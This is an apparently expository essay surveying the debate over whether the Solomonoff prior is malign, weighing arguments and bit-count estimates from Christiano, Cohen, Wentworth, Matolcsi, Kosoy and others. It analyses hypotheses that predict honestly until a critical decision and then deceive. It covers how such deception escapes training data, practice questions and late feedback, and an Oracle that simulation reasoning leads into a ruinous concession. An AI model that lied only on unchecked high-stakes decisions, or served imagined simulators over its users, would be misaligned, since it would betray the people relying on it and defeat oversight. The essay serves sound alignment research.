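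Cohen later agreed that agents who write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world make it slightly more probable that the output contains that string, because an output rule that copies something from the world is simpler than one that generates it from scratch. He still thought this gave them extremely limited and imprecise control. Christiano conceded that the camera has two advantages, though he considers both small. It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting things that an output rule might read instead. The exchange makes Cohen's claim of impossibility look weak, but it doesn't establish how many bits the agents would need.

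### Channels that start too early or run too fast

Some simple channels are beyond the agents' control. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a program that reads one Game of Life cell starting at the first time step. By the time agents evolve, the program has already printed a long string that they could not influence and that is very unlikely to match any data they would have wanted to imitate. Similarly, most places in our own universe are too far away for anything we do to ever reach them.

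Xu reports Christiano's reply that the intended hypothesis needs a late start too, because someone switched the camera on at a particular time. The agents can also wait for a round number of steps, which the camera's owners had no reason to do. Specifying an arbitrary step among the first 10^60 takes about 200 bits, but the instruction "start at step 10^60" is only slightly longer than "start at step 0".

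If the program instead starts printing when a certain pattern appears, the agents have the same advantage. They can take as long as they like to prepare a pattern that almost never occurs by chance, such as the first thousand primes in binary, whereas the camera's owners would have to produce it by accident.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives more reason to doubt that such agents could succeed. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with observing that pointers to very late times may be too complicated, in which case intelligent life has to evolve fairly quickly. A program could avoid such pointers by containing a description of intelligence and waiting until something matches it. But Wyeth points out that the program could then use this description to find the predictor directly, without any agents.

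Speed is a smaller problem. A simple program might read a cell at every time step, and agents who can simulate the Earth probably can't do so fast enough to supply a new bit that often. Xu answers that they could finish the simulation first and broadcast the stored results afterwards. The physics of their universe might still prevent any machine from setting a cell to an arbitrary value at every step, just as the speed of light limits machines in ours. The agents would then use the simplest channel they can control. If the program for that channel reads only every thousandth step, the extra instruction adds about 10 bits at most to its length.

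### Cohen's ledger in bits

Cohen thinks the agents should be compared with a program that finds important data streams without any agents, rather than with a random output rule. Both routes still have to single out this camera from the same set of streams, which adds the same description length to each. The comparison therefore depends on the description length needed to get a program to sample important streams at all, which Cohen estimated for both routes.

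| What has to happen or be specified | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send samples of important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to turn at a critical prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents' route | 96 | |
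| A program that samples important streams directly | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 in its favour.

Cohen's estimates are intuitions. Each range is a 50 percent interval for the estimate he would reach after another hour of thought, rather than for the true number. He adds that the ranges are correlated, so the errors in different rows may not average out.

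Christiano disputed several rows. The fourth and fifth together take 20 bits, which means that only about one civilisation in a million tries to corrupt important predictions. He called this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen kept the rows separate because he thinks 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to influence their output would do so to keep their simulation running. Christiano doesn't think anyone is running the simulation, so he would combine the rows into a single decision to influence predictors.

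Christiano also asked whether the third row meant the number of bits needed to specify the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. Cohen preferred to speak of channels that agents successfully control, but the question led him to lower his estimate from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. This brings the agents' total to 81 bits and still leaves the direct program with a 51-bit advantage.

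A more serious challenge concerns the direct program, which has to scan possible worlds for data streams that matter to someone's decisions. Christiano replied that a program could instead scan for something easier to recognise, such as a signal that agents built to be found. He thinks it extremely likely that some such beacon has a shorter description than "important data stream". This search would replace the first three rows. It would also make most of the fourth unnecessary, because a civilisation that builds beacons has already decided to send something.

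Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. But he pointed out that the beacon search must also convert the beacons' physical form into bits and, if it finds several, combine them or decide which comes first. His very preliminary guess was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. The next table shows how the result changes if we vary the disputed entries within the limits the two men discussed.

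| Assumption | Agents | Direct program | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's original estimates | 96 | 30 | direct, by 66 bits |
| Third row lowered to 25 | 81 | 30 | direct, by 51 bits |
| Third row at 25, direct program at the top of its range | 81 | 100 | agents, by 19 bits |
| Beacon search costs 30; fourth and fifth rows unchanged | 50 | 30 | direct, by 20 bits |
| Beacon search costs 30; no fourth row | 35 | 30 | direct, by 5 bits |
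| Beacon search costs 15; no fourth row | 20 | 30 | agents, by 10 bits |

A lead of 66 bits would settle the matter in practice, but with a lead of 5 bits the odds against the agents would be only 32 to 1, leaving them about 3 percent of the combined weight. Nearly all the variation in the table depends on whether agents can make something that a short program recognises more easily than it recognises importance. Nobody has written either search program, so we can use the table to locate the disagreement but not to resolve it.

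### Predictors that nobody can simulate

The agents also have to know what to send, which means studying people in other worlds who use the Solomonoff prior. But as nostalgebraist objects, the prior is uncomputable. Any world where people really use it must be uncomputable too, so agents inside a program can't simulate it. People in a computable world can only use an approximation of the prior.

Under the second possibility, the agents certainly affect the Solomonoff prior, because it includes their program, but they can't calculate what effects they would like to have on it. They can study the approximation, but their behaviour may not affect an approximation made by someone else.

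A predictor that resembles the Solomonoff prior has to consider many programs, including the agents' own. So when the agents simulate a world with such a predictor, their simulation includes the predictor's calculations, which include a copy of the agents' world. Every layer also contains irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so each runs more slowly than the one outside it. If the innermost copy runs a thousand times slower than the original, it has only reached year 10 million when the agents are 10 billion years into their history. nostalgebraist argues that by the time the simulation shows the predictor reading the agents' output, they are far past the moment when they could have changed it.

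He allows that the agents could partly get around this delay by reasoning ahead of the simulation. They might guess that a channel used once will be used again. But to choose what to send, they would have to forecast events in the other world over a very long period.

Nostalgebraist also argues that the agents couldn't influence the predictors people actually build. Someone with a decision to make can't wait for a program to simulate a universe, so a useful predictor gives more weight to fast programs, and the agents' program is short but extremely slow. In his view, the agents can reason about these practical predictors, but the prior they can influence is the Solomonoff prior, which they can't reason about well.

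A commenter made the same point with a cruder version of the attack. Suppose our universe had a centre that a short program could specify, and we left a plaque there in case anyone elsewhere ran the program and looked. Anyone approximating the Solomonoff prior with computers like ours would give the plaque no weight, because they couldn't run the program long enough to reach it. A civilisation with vastly more computing power could, and its approximation would include the message.

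Christiano instead worries about people who reason abstractly about what the prior would predict without running the programs, much as a mathematician can prove something about a calculation that would take too long to carry out. They could therefore give weight to a slow program. This partly answers the objection about speed, but only for people who deliberately base decisions on the ideal prior.

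### Influence without a full simulation

A general doubt about searches underlies these objections. If one candidate understands the whole search well enough to steer it, the other candidates seem unnecessary, since we could ask that one what the search will find. The agents need a gap between what it takes to use a predictor and what it takes to understand it well enough to influence it. When nostalgebraist raised this doubt, he said he had never seen a defender of the argument address it.

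One commenter replied that such gaps are common. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and can exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government. A second commenter objected that the other nine can do the same. But some experts will still do it better than others, and the first commenter's argument requires only one who is better than the rest.

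Another reply used a puzzle in which several skilled mathematicians, each with different measurements of a pyramid, have to find its volume. Any of them can work out, without simulating anybody's brain, who has enough information for an exact answer and who can only find upper and lower limits. Similarly, agents might work out what kinds of worlds are common, what kinds of predictors people there would build, and which decisions would depend on those predictors. The commenter called this speculative and knew of no proof that it is possible.

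These replies are strongest against the objection about delay. A simulation that contains its own simulator always lags behind, but a general argument about what predictors do doesn't depend on a simulation keeping up. The replies help less with the contents of the message, because the agents have to match every bit of a camera recording up to the critical prediction, and they can't work out the exact brightness of a pixel from knowing what kinds of decisions people make.

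### When a good approximation misleads

The first commenter also defended how Christiano's argument treats approximation. Theorists often study an idealised case and correct for the differences later. The agents want to approximate the prior as well as possible, so a first analysis may as well assume that they do so perfectly.

In his answer, nostalgebraist distinguishes idealisations that nearly hold from ones that fail completely. Engineers can sometimes ignore a small quantity because its effects are small too. But air flowing past a wing behaves differently in a thin layer at the surface, and ignoring that layer makes the calculated forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. Mathematicians call this a *singular perturbation problem*, meaning that a small departure from the ideal case changes the result qualitatively.

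He suspects that the malign prior argument is such a case because it refers to itself. If the agents had the exact prior, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside, and one analysis would cover both. With an approximation, the agents study a predictor that contains cruder versions of the agents, who study a still cruder predictor, and so on. The result depends on the whole series, and he doesn't know whether it converges. The agents also can't know when they have made the error as small as they want, because no one can compute how far an approximation is from the Solomonoff prior. Giving the agents access to the exact prior doesn't help either, because a prior over programs with that access is no longer the Solomonoff prior.

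The commenter thought that treating the inner layers crudely was still a reasonable start. A chess program has to calculate how its opponent will anticipate its replies, and it plays quite well even if it treats moves deep in the calculation as random. He also pointed to *reflective oracles*, which Christiano helped to develop. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They avoid contradictions by giving random answers where no definite answer would be consistent.

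Another participant doubted that agents could send a message this way. If they look up their own future output and then do the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin toss, and the message is noise. If they do whatever the oracle predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing specifies which one the oracle gives. The commenter replied that ruling out most of the possibilities conveys information. With 2^100 possible actions and only two consistent outcomes, the answer carries 99 bits. Both agreed that they needed a formal model, which neither had. So nostalgebraist has shown that the argument assumes something about approximation without proving it, but his claim that the assumption fails is also a conjecture.

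### What the attempt would cost

Even agents who could do all this might have better uses for the computing power that the simulations require. Xu replies that the amount of computation is largely fixed, while the number of worlds to influence is large. Christiano similarly argues that the agents can do the calculations once and send the results over many channels. Agents in worlds with a great deal of computing power would need only a small share of it to study simpler worlds.

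Christiano also thinks they could give up less on average by acting only with a small probability. Cohen compared this to a shopper who thinks $100 is too much for a pair of shoes and so buys them with a probability of 1 percent. The expected price falls to $1, but the shopper gets only a hundredth of a pair on average. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight, as in his example of agents with a 1,000-to-1 lead. This works only if the agents start far ahead.

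Simulating history may take the most computation. Christiano admits that an exact simulation of the past might predict the data much better than a rough one, and might take a great deal of computation. If a rough simulation made the agents' predictions worse by a thousandth of a bit per bit of data, they would fall 8,000 bits behind the intended hypothesis over one megabyte, which is more than the whole length of some of the programs in the typist example.

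Christiano concludes that the true Solomonoff prior might therefore be harmless once it has enough real data. He doesn't think this would protect people who only reason about the prior, because they are no better than the agents at checking whether a simulated history is exact. He also notes that it wouldn't matter if most worlds were too small for exact simulations, provided some agents in very large worlds cared about small ones like ours.

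### Rival agents

Agents want different things, and if as many of them pushed a prediction one way as the other, their efforts might cancel. Agents who foresaw this might not try. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with description length that one world may dominate any given decision. If the simplest world whose agents care about a decision has a description 10 bits shorter than the next simplest, it has about 1,000 times the weight. Agents with different values would also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over the same one.

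Suppose instead that 100 worlds have equal weight and conflicting aims. Xu suggests that each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1 percent, so that each gets a hundredth of the resources on average. But if they decide independently, exactly one acts only about 37 percent of the time. None acts in another 37 percent of cases, and in the remaining 26 percent at least two act and interfere with each other.

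The agents would do better with an agreement. Xu and Christiano both mention *acausal trade*, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. Christiano expects agents to reach such bargains early and use their influence to promote a compromise between their values, but he describes this as a minority view. Wyeth sees a difficulty, since the inhabitants of computable worlds have no access to the Solomonoff prior and may be unable to reason about one another well enough to coordinate.

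Even if the agents' efforts cancelled out, the predictions wouldn't be accurate. Suppose the agents together have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis and split evenly between predicting 0 and 1 for the next bit. The predictor then gives each bit a probability of about 50 percent, even if the intended hypothesis gives the correct one a probability of 100 percent. Rivalry protects the predictor only if it deters most of the agents from trying. Christiano doubts that it would, because when there are few manipulators, any civilisation that joins them stands to gain a lot. He expects civilisations to keep joining until that gain has shrunk, and by then the manipulators would have most of the weight.

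### Counting worlds against targets

A commenter under Xu's essay complains that verbal arguments of this kind make it hard to "count the number of pigeons versus the number of holes". The pigeons are worlds full of agents, and the holes are people who use the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. The commenter asks how many of each there are among programs up to a given length, and notes that none of the objections and replies Xu discusses addresses this question.

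The agents' weight on each data stream depends on how many worlds contain them and how many streams they target. Suppose 1,000 equally weighted worlds contain agents, and each world divides its efforts evenly among the same billion streams. Each stream then gets a millionth of one world's weight, which puts the agents about 20 bits behind a single world that targeted only that stream. If a billion worlds divided their efforts among 1,000 streams, each stream would get a million times one world's weight, and the agents would be about 20 bits ahead.

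Concentrating on fewer streams doesn't necessarily help. Cohen points out that agents who narrow their choice by 7 bits have only about a 1 percent chance of including our stream. If agents in different worlds choose different streams, about 1 percent of them will choose ours, which cancels the 7 bits they saved.

Christiano thinks that picking one target from those the agents care about takes rather few bits. He may be right if very few people anywhere make important decisions with such a prior. But using even a close approximation would take an enormous amount of computing power, and the commenter suggests that the worlds with that much might be the same ones that produce the agents. In that case, the number of targets would grow along with the number of attackers, and having more simple, habitable worlds wouldn't by itself favour the agents.

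## Whether more data removes the malign hypotheses

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the malign prior argument must go wrong somewhere because it seems to conflict with the guarantee that, with enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, he argues that agents who distort predictions make their own program less accurate than the best one, so it must eventually lose its weight. He writes that in the long run these agents have "zero degrees of freedom to use for influence".

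Wentworth doesn't think the targeting advantage changes this. Agents can concentrate on worlds whose priors favour their program, but they still fall behind if they depart from the best available prediction there. So the remedy would be to give the predictor plenty of data before using it. He admits that nobody can work out how much data is enough, because the guarantee contains a constant that no program can compute.

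### What the guarantee permits

Suppose the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, a malign hypothesis is 980 bits long, and every other program has already failed. The two agree on every bit until a critical prediction, where the camera is about to record a 1 and the agents send a 0. The malign hypothesis has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the intended one. It has the same lead whether the two have matched a thousand bits of data or a trillion.

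The predictor therefore gives the 1 a probability of about one in a million. The prediction fails, and the loss is about 20 bits.

| Stage | Loss at this stage | Total loss | Odds, malign to intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data before the critical bit | 980 bits | 980 bits | 2^20 to 1 |
| The critical bit | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 to 1 |
| All data afterwards | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 to 1 |

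The guarantee limits the predictor's total loss to 1,000 bits, the length of the intended hypothesis, and the predictor stays within that limit. Most of the loss comes early, while many other programs still have weight. Averaged over ten million predictions, the critical error adds 0.000002 bits per prediction, so a test of average accuracy would barely detect it.

Wentworth is right that the agents lose their influence once they use it, but the agents Christiano describes need to mislead the predictor only once to change the particular decision they care about. Earlier data can't prevent this, because the malign hypothesis and the correct one make the same predictions about all of it.

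More data helps against a malign hypothesis that predicts slightly worse than the intended one, for example because its agents can run only a rough simulation of history. Let s be the intended hypothesis's current share of the remaining weight. The intended hypothesis will match all the future data, so the predictor gives that data a probability of at least s. The predictor's total future loss is therefore at most log₂(1/s) bits. In the example, s is about one in a million just before the critical bit, which leaves room for 20 more bits of loss. Data makes the predictor safer by raising s, which doesn't change while the leading hypotheses agree. Nobody can calculate s, since that would require the weight of every surviving program.

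### How many costly errors fit under the limit

Suppose the predictor makes n errors, where an error means giving the actual bit a probability of 2^(−k) or less. Each error adds at least k bits to the total loss, so n errors add at least n × k bits. The total loss is at most K, the length of the shortest correct program, so n can be at most K/k.

If the intended hypothesis is K bits long, it allows up to K/k errors of k bits each. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, that is 100 errors of 10 bits each, or 50 of 20 bits each. With k = 1, the limit is the familiar K wrong guesses.

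A series of malign hypotheses could come close to the limit. For example, if the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, there could be malign programs of 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 980 bits, each of which makes one false prediction and is then ruled out. Whenever one fails, the next is at least 20 bits shorter than any other remaining hypothesis, so the predictor makes 49 critical errors before it follows the intended one. This is unrealistic, because a program containing agents surely needs more than 20 bits. If the shortest one needed 900 bits, it would be 100 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, which leaves room for only five such errors.

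The limit applies to the total loss, so it doesn't determine which predictions will fail. The total is the same whether the errors fall on frames of an empty corridor or on frames someone uses to make a decision. An ordinary wrong hypothesis has no tendency to fail where failure does the most harm, but agents who understood the decisions would fail there deliberately.

Christiano gives an extreme example in *Online guarantees and AI control*. Suppose we know only that a predictor's total score is at least as good as any human's. Suppose also that it can predict trivial details that look random to people. Each detail it predicts correctly can offset one completely wrong answer on an important decision. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still match the best human.

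Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural and suggests excluding it with a stronger requirement, though he finds this solution unsatisfying. The predictor would also have to do as well as a person who can consult it, and that person could ignore it on important decisions. The Solomonoff prior leaves less room for the trick because the agents' hypotheses compete with the intended one. No hypothesis can gain weight relative to a rival that already predicts everything correctly, so the agents can only use up their initial lead.

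Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with guarantees of this general kind assume that every mistake is recoverable. In their setup, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum, and can ask a mentor only a limited number of questions. If 999 rounds have a payoff of 1 and one round has a payoff of 0, the average is 0.999, but the product is 0.

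### When the prediction changes the data

Wentworth also argues that the guarantee applies only if a program generates the data. Because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, a world that contains a second copy of the predictor, or that responds to the predictor's output, may produce an endless data stream that no program can reproduce. There would then be no K to limit the total loss.

He gives three examples. One is AIXI, whose later observations depend on its present actions. Another is the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction machine in a story about self-fulfilling prophecies. In the third, someone uses a copy of the predictor to learn what the original will predict, then makes the opposite happen every time. Almost any program would do better than the predictor in that world.

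Agents can also avoid making a false prediction by choosing a self-fulfilling one. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a sound bank will fail, depositors read the forecast, and their withdrawals make the bank fail. Because the forecast came true, the agents' hypothesis keeps its weight, and they can do the same again. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the bank survives and the hypothesis loses weight.

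Wentworth concludes that the Solomonoff prior is malign only in certain environments, because agents need outside conditions such as feedback loops or other agents before they can take over. He thinks the underlying problems are *reflection*, where a predictor has to reason about its own predictions, and *embeddedness*, where the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Researchers already knew that Solomonoff induction handles both badly. He expects that a better general method for handling these problems will also eliminate the malign agents, without a separate solution.

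The 20-bit example doesn't depend on agents who react to predictions, though the real world contains such agents, as Wentworth acknowledges. The critical bit could be a 1 whatever anyone predicts, and a 1,000-bit program could generate the entire stream. The guarantee would then hold in full, and the predictor would still be wrong on the one occasion when a decision depended on its prediction. So solving reflection and embeddedness wouldn't by itself rule out this kind of failure.

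### Whether feedback arrives in time

Christiano replied to Wentworth that two conditions are enough for malign behaviour: people can't get feedback on some important decisions, and agents in the prior can recognise those decisions. The agents can then be honest everywhere else. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe.

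Feedback matters because a hypothesis loses weight only when an observation contradicts it. Suppose people ask the predictor what would happen if they built a certain machine, it predicts an explosion, and they don't build it, so no observation ever tests the answer. The agents could lie about a thousand such proposals without their hypothesis losing any weight, and the limit of K/k wouldn't apply because it covers only predictions that are later checked against data.

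Late feedback is nearly as bad as none. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room, after which someone feeds the person's answers into the predictor. During that year, other people use the predictor to learn what the answers will be. Suppose they ask for 1,000 answers, and a malign hypothesis with a 20-bit lead gets all of them wrong. When the true answers arrive, the first one rules out the malign hypothesis and adds 20 bits to the predictor's loss, and the other 999 add nothing. The total loss is the same as for a single error, although people have spent a year acting on 1,000 false answers.

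Christiano didn't see how a better treatment of embeddedness would help. Replacing Solomonoff induction with an idealised reflective oracle seemed to him to leave the same problem. People in a computable world who estimate the prior by mathematical reasoning might also be vulnerable. But he agreed with Wentworth that the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The problem arises when people are much weaker than the agents inside their own prior, a situation he thought they should avoid for other reasons.

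Wentworth accepted that feedback was a better way to frame the issue, but he took it to mean mainly information about which decision is correct. If people can tell the correct answer for every class of problems that an agent in the prior could recognise, they can put examples of each class into the training data. The agents then lose their weight before anyone relies on the predictor, so it doesn't matter whether feedback arrives during use or whether people could survive a catastrophe.

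Christiano answered that even if people know the correct answers, they must still find the inputs on which the agents would lie. People could search for these inputs in advance, as in *adversarial training*, where developers look for inputs that make a system fail. Or they could wait for failures and correct them, provided none is catastrophic. If neither is possible, the first input that triggers a lie could be fatal, even though people would have recognised the right answer.

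A practice question removes a malign hypothesis only if the hypothesis gets it wrong. If the agents intend to lie only about decisions worth more than a billion dollars, a million correctly labelled questions about smaller decisions will not reduce their lead. Questions about large decisions may also fail to catch them if they can tell practice from real use. Wentworth's remedy therefore needs examples that the agents can't distinguish from the occasions when they intend to lie. This requirement is far more demanding than his original suggestion of using enough data.

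### Induction with limits on length and time

The same disagreement came up in 2025 in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, this time about a predictor that a computer could run in principle. One commenter proposed *cut-off induction*, which considers only programs of a fixed length N and stops each after T steps. Every program starts with the same weight, which still favours short ones, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation from indifference.

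Lucius Bushnaq derives an error limit for this method in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). For any program P that fits within the cut-offs, the predictor's total expected loss is at most K(P) bits more than P's own, where K(P) is the length of P's shortest version. The proof doesn't assume that later questions resemble earlier ones, so the limit still holds if people train the predictor on one kind of question and use it on another. Bushnaq says he doesn't know why fast programs predict so much of the real world well in practice.

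Another participant objected that a time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The surviving programs wouldn't be theories of the world in the ordinary sense, and one of them might be a second, more efficient inductor with a better prior. The commenter who had proposed the method didn't mind, since he only wanted a computable predictor that worked well. He also doubted that a program running another program would often be the shortest option. The critic thought it could be, because many inductors have shorter descriptions than a moderately complex world.

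The critic then asked how anyone could know that such programs would generalise well and have no goals of their own. The proposer pointed to the error bounds. The critic replied that a program with goals can also have a very low average error. He said it can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that serves its goals, and could also lie about the results of actions that people are unlikely to take. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds would rule out programs with goals.

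The critic described the bounds as asymptotic or average-case. The proposer correctly answered that his bound covers the total expected error over all the data, however little there is. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so a malign program with a 20-bit lead can stay within it while getting a critical prediction wrong, just as it can under the full Solomonoff prior.

The limit for cut-off induction can be much looser, because the best honest program within the cut-offs may be imperfect. Suppose P loses 0.01 bits on each bit of data, or 10,000 bits over a million. A malign program that loses only 0.005 bits on each could make 250 errors of 20 bits each and still match P's total. Christiano's predictor with its stock of points would then be possible again. But the time limit probably excludes programs that simulate a universe until agents evolve. Any malign program would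 have to contain its agent more directly, so we can't use the estimates for agents in simple worlds to judge how likely it is.

### How slowly the fear fades

Wyeth gives a different reason to expect data to help. In his version of the argument, Adversaria runs simulations of Predictoria and interferes with them at pivotal moments. He treats all these simulations as one hypothesis, in which Predictoria's physics is fixed but the moment of interference is unknown. If a pivotal moment passes without interference, the hypothesis loses some weight.

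Pivotal moments have short descriptions, and there aren't many short descriptions. Fewer than 2^21 strings have 20 bits or fewer, so at most about two million moments can have descriptions that short. A century contains about three billion seconds, so at most one second in 1,500 can have such a description. Over a thousand years, the proportion falls to at most one in 15,000. As pivotal moments become rarer, Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation that Adversaria interferes with.

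Wyeth regards this step as fairly clear-cut but doesn't think it defeats the malign prior argument, because description length grows very slowly with time. When a world becomes ten times older, describing a typical second of its history takes only about 3.3 more bits. However old the world gets, there are also later moments with unusually short descriptions, such as the trillionth second. Predictoria could therefore fear interference for many years, especially around important events.

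The limit on future loss gives a rough idea of how long the possibility of interference could affect predictions. Suppose the simulation hypothesis starts with a 20-bit lead, Predictoria is real, and interference never comes. Each time the predictor gives interference a probability of at least 1 percent and nothing happens, it loses at least 0.0145 bits. This can happen about 1,380 times before the 20 bits run out. At once a month, that could take about 115 years.

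Wei Dai suggested that Adversaria could keep its weight by restarting its simulations. After interfering with a simulation and watching the results for a while, it could stop that simulation and use the computing power for a new one, starting from a Predictoria that has seen no interference. Some simulations would then always match everything Predictoria had observed. But each new simulation needs its own pointer, and the weights of all the pointers have a fixed total, so the simulations still to come must have less and less weight in the long run, even if Adversaria never stops producing them.

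The decline may also come too late to prevent an irreversible decision. One commenter imagined simulators who promise a reward to anyone who builds a copy of them and hands over all power. Predictoria would discover that the promise was false only after it had handed over power.

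## Whether taking the simulation seriously is a mistake

Whether Predictoria's fear of interference is a mistake depends on how likely interference is. Suppose 1,000 identical computers have received the same data. One is in the real world, and the other 999 are in simulations whose makers are about to change the next bit. A predictor that gives the change a probability of 99.9 percent is well calibrated, because the change will happen on 999 of the 1,000 computers. The person who relies on the real one still gets a wrong answer. So a prior can mislead its user even if the probabilities it assigns are reasonable. To show that they are unreasonable, a critic has to find an error in the weight the prior gives the simulations.

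### An oracle that suspects it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024) claims in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that Christiano's argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior. In his example, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. An alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of their choice ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice, because humanity would very probably win and giving in would mean a large and unjust loss.

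The Oracle then recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may greatly outnumber real ones. A simulation that contains only an Oracle and its observations would take little computing power, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for every real one of this importance. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It has never seen the simulators interfere, but they might be waiting until after the decision.

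The Oracle next considers why anyone would run such a simulation. One reason would be to make real-world Oracles suspect that they are in one, and so to influence the civilisations that rely on them. The Oracle judges that human values are unusual and that the aliens' values are more common, so simulators probably favour the aliens. Such simulators would show the Oracle a president who disapproves after a war and approves after a concession. The Oracle therefore predicts approval for the concession, and the humans give in.

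The simulators don't have to agree for this to work. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for each real one, and that 600 of the simulations reward a concession while 400 reward a war. The Oracle then gives approval a probability of about 60 percent after a concession and 40 percent after a war. The real case, in which war would succeed, changes these figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the simulations split 500 to 500, the real case would make approval more likely after a war, but only by 50.05 percent to 49.95.

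So a lot depends on the estimate of the simulators' values. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objected that nobody can make this estimate, because the idea that we are in some simulation is compatible with every observation, so we can't learn from it what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that if only one world like Adversaria exists, the Solomonoff prior will predict its values, and that if there are several, their values may still have enough in common to push predictions in the same direction. Matolcsi suggests that all simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the possible simulators want and then serves them.

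### Where the Solomonoff prior comes in

Matolcsi needs the Solomonoff prior only if the universe is infinite. In that case, there would be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so it makes no sense to say one kind outnumbers the other. A reasoner instead needs to give every moment in every universe a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The Solomonoff prior does this by giving more weight to universes with short descriptions, and to moments that are easy to locate within them.

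In the story of the Oracle, the simulators need a lot of computing power so that they can run many simulations. Under the Solomonoff prior, they instead need a universe with a short description, and a single simulation may be enough if they run it in a place that is easy to specify. Matolcsi finds it very odd to give more weight to moments that are easier to specify. A friend who accepts this weighting told him that humanity greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because moments near such a conspicuous event get more weight.

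Critics have asked whether civilisations can arise in very simple worlds, whether they could control a simple output channel, and how anyone could use a prior that nobody can compute. Matolcsi considers these questions basically irrelevant, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle only needs reasonable guesses about them. This argument avoids the objections about output channels and uncomputability, but it depends on the number of simulations instead of program lengths, and that number is also unknown.

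### The farmer's objection and the question of stakes

Matolcsi blames the bad outcome on two things, the first being that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. When the aliens take over a border planet, a poor farmer asks the Oracle why anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence Oracles. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer knows that he exists, which counts against a simulation containing only an Oracle, but the Oracle can't observe his existence directly.

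The other cause, which Matolcsi thinks is more important, is that the humans asked for probabilities when they needed expected values. Even an Oracle that took the farmer's existence for granted might conclude that someone was simulating the whole Earth, since influence over an entire universe would be worth far more than the resources the simulation used. But the border matters much more if it is real, because in a simulation run on few resources, the humans control only what the simulators have set aside for them.

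Suppose again that there are 1,000 simulated decisions for each real one, and that all the simulators reward a concession. The probability of approval is then 99.9 percent for the concession and 0.1 percent for war. Suppose also that the real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. Choosing war gains 1,000,000 units in the one real case, and choosing the concession gains 1,000 units across all the simulated cases. War is better by 1,000 to 1, even though the president will almost certainly disapprove of it.

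Matolcsi reasons about his own life in the same way. He believes that while he writes about simulations he is probably in a short one, because simulators would be more interested in those moments than in his time on the beach. He thinks there is a decent chance that he will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes. He still acts almost entirely as if he were in the real world, and he would turn down a $100 bet on the message because the money would be worthless to him if his world were about to end.

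The result depends on the assumption that little is at stake in a simulation. Matolcsi notes that simulators with an enormous universe could run large simulations, or reward people with resources outside the simulation. He answers that the right choice would matter even more if we ourselves lived in such a universe, so real decisions still count for more overall. That may be true of typical simulators, but a particular offer could still be worth more than everything we would lose by accepting it.

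### Why the Holy One suspects a simulation and the milkmaid doesn't

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* links the problem to the prior's unintuitive notion of simplicity, which ignores running time. Kosoy disagrees in her review and thinks three conditions are enough to cause it: a bias towards simple explanations, a cartesian predictor, and the reasoning power to estimate what kinds of universes are common and what their inhabitants want. She calls this kind of estimate "metacosmology". A prior that penalised slow programs could meet all three conditions.

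In Kosoy's illustration, you wake up without memories in a world called Bayaria, where seven wizards have summoned you, the Holy One, to save them from creatures that are breaking into their universe. You are far more intelligent than the wizards and soon understand the laws of their world, but you can't explain why you are the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. You find a possible answer in metacosmology: civilisations in many simple universes would want to simulate this world from your point of view, and would store the simulation at a location with a short description so that you would conclude you were in it. You accept this and set out to give the simulators what they want.

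Kosoy stresses that the simulation hypothesis explains Bayaria's laws no better than the ordinary hypothesis does. Its advantage comes from the pointer, as these invented bit counts illustrate.

| Hypothesis | Simulators' universe | Laws of Bayaria | Pointer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy One, real | 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Holy One, simulated | 100 | 200 | 50 | 350 |
| Milkmaid, real | 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
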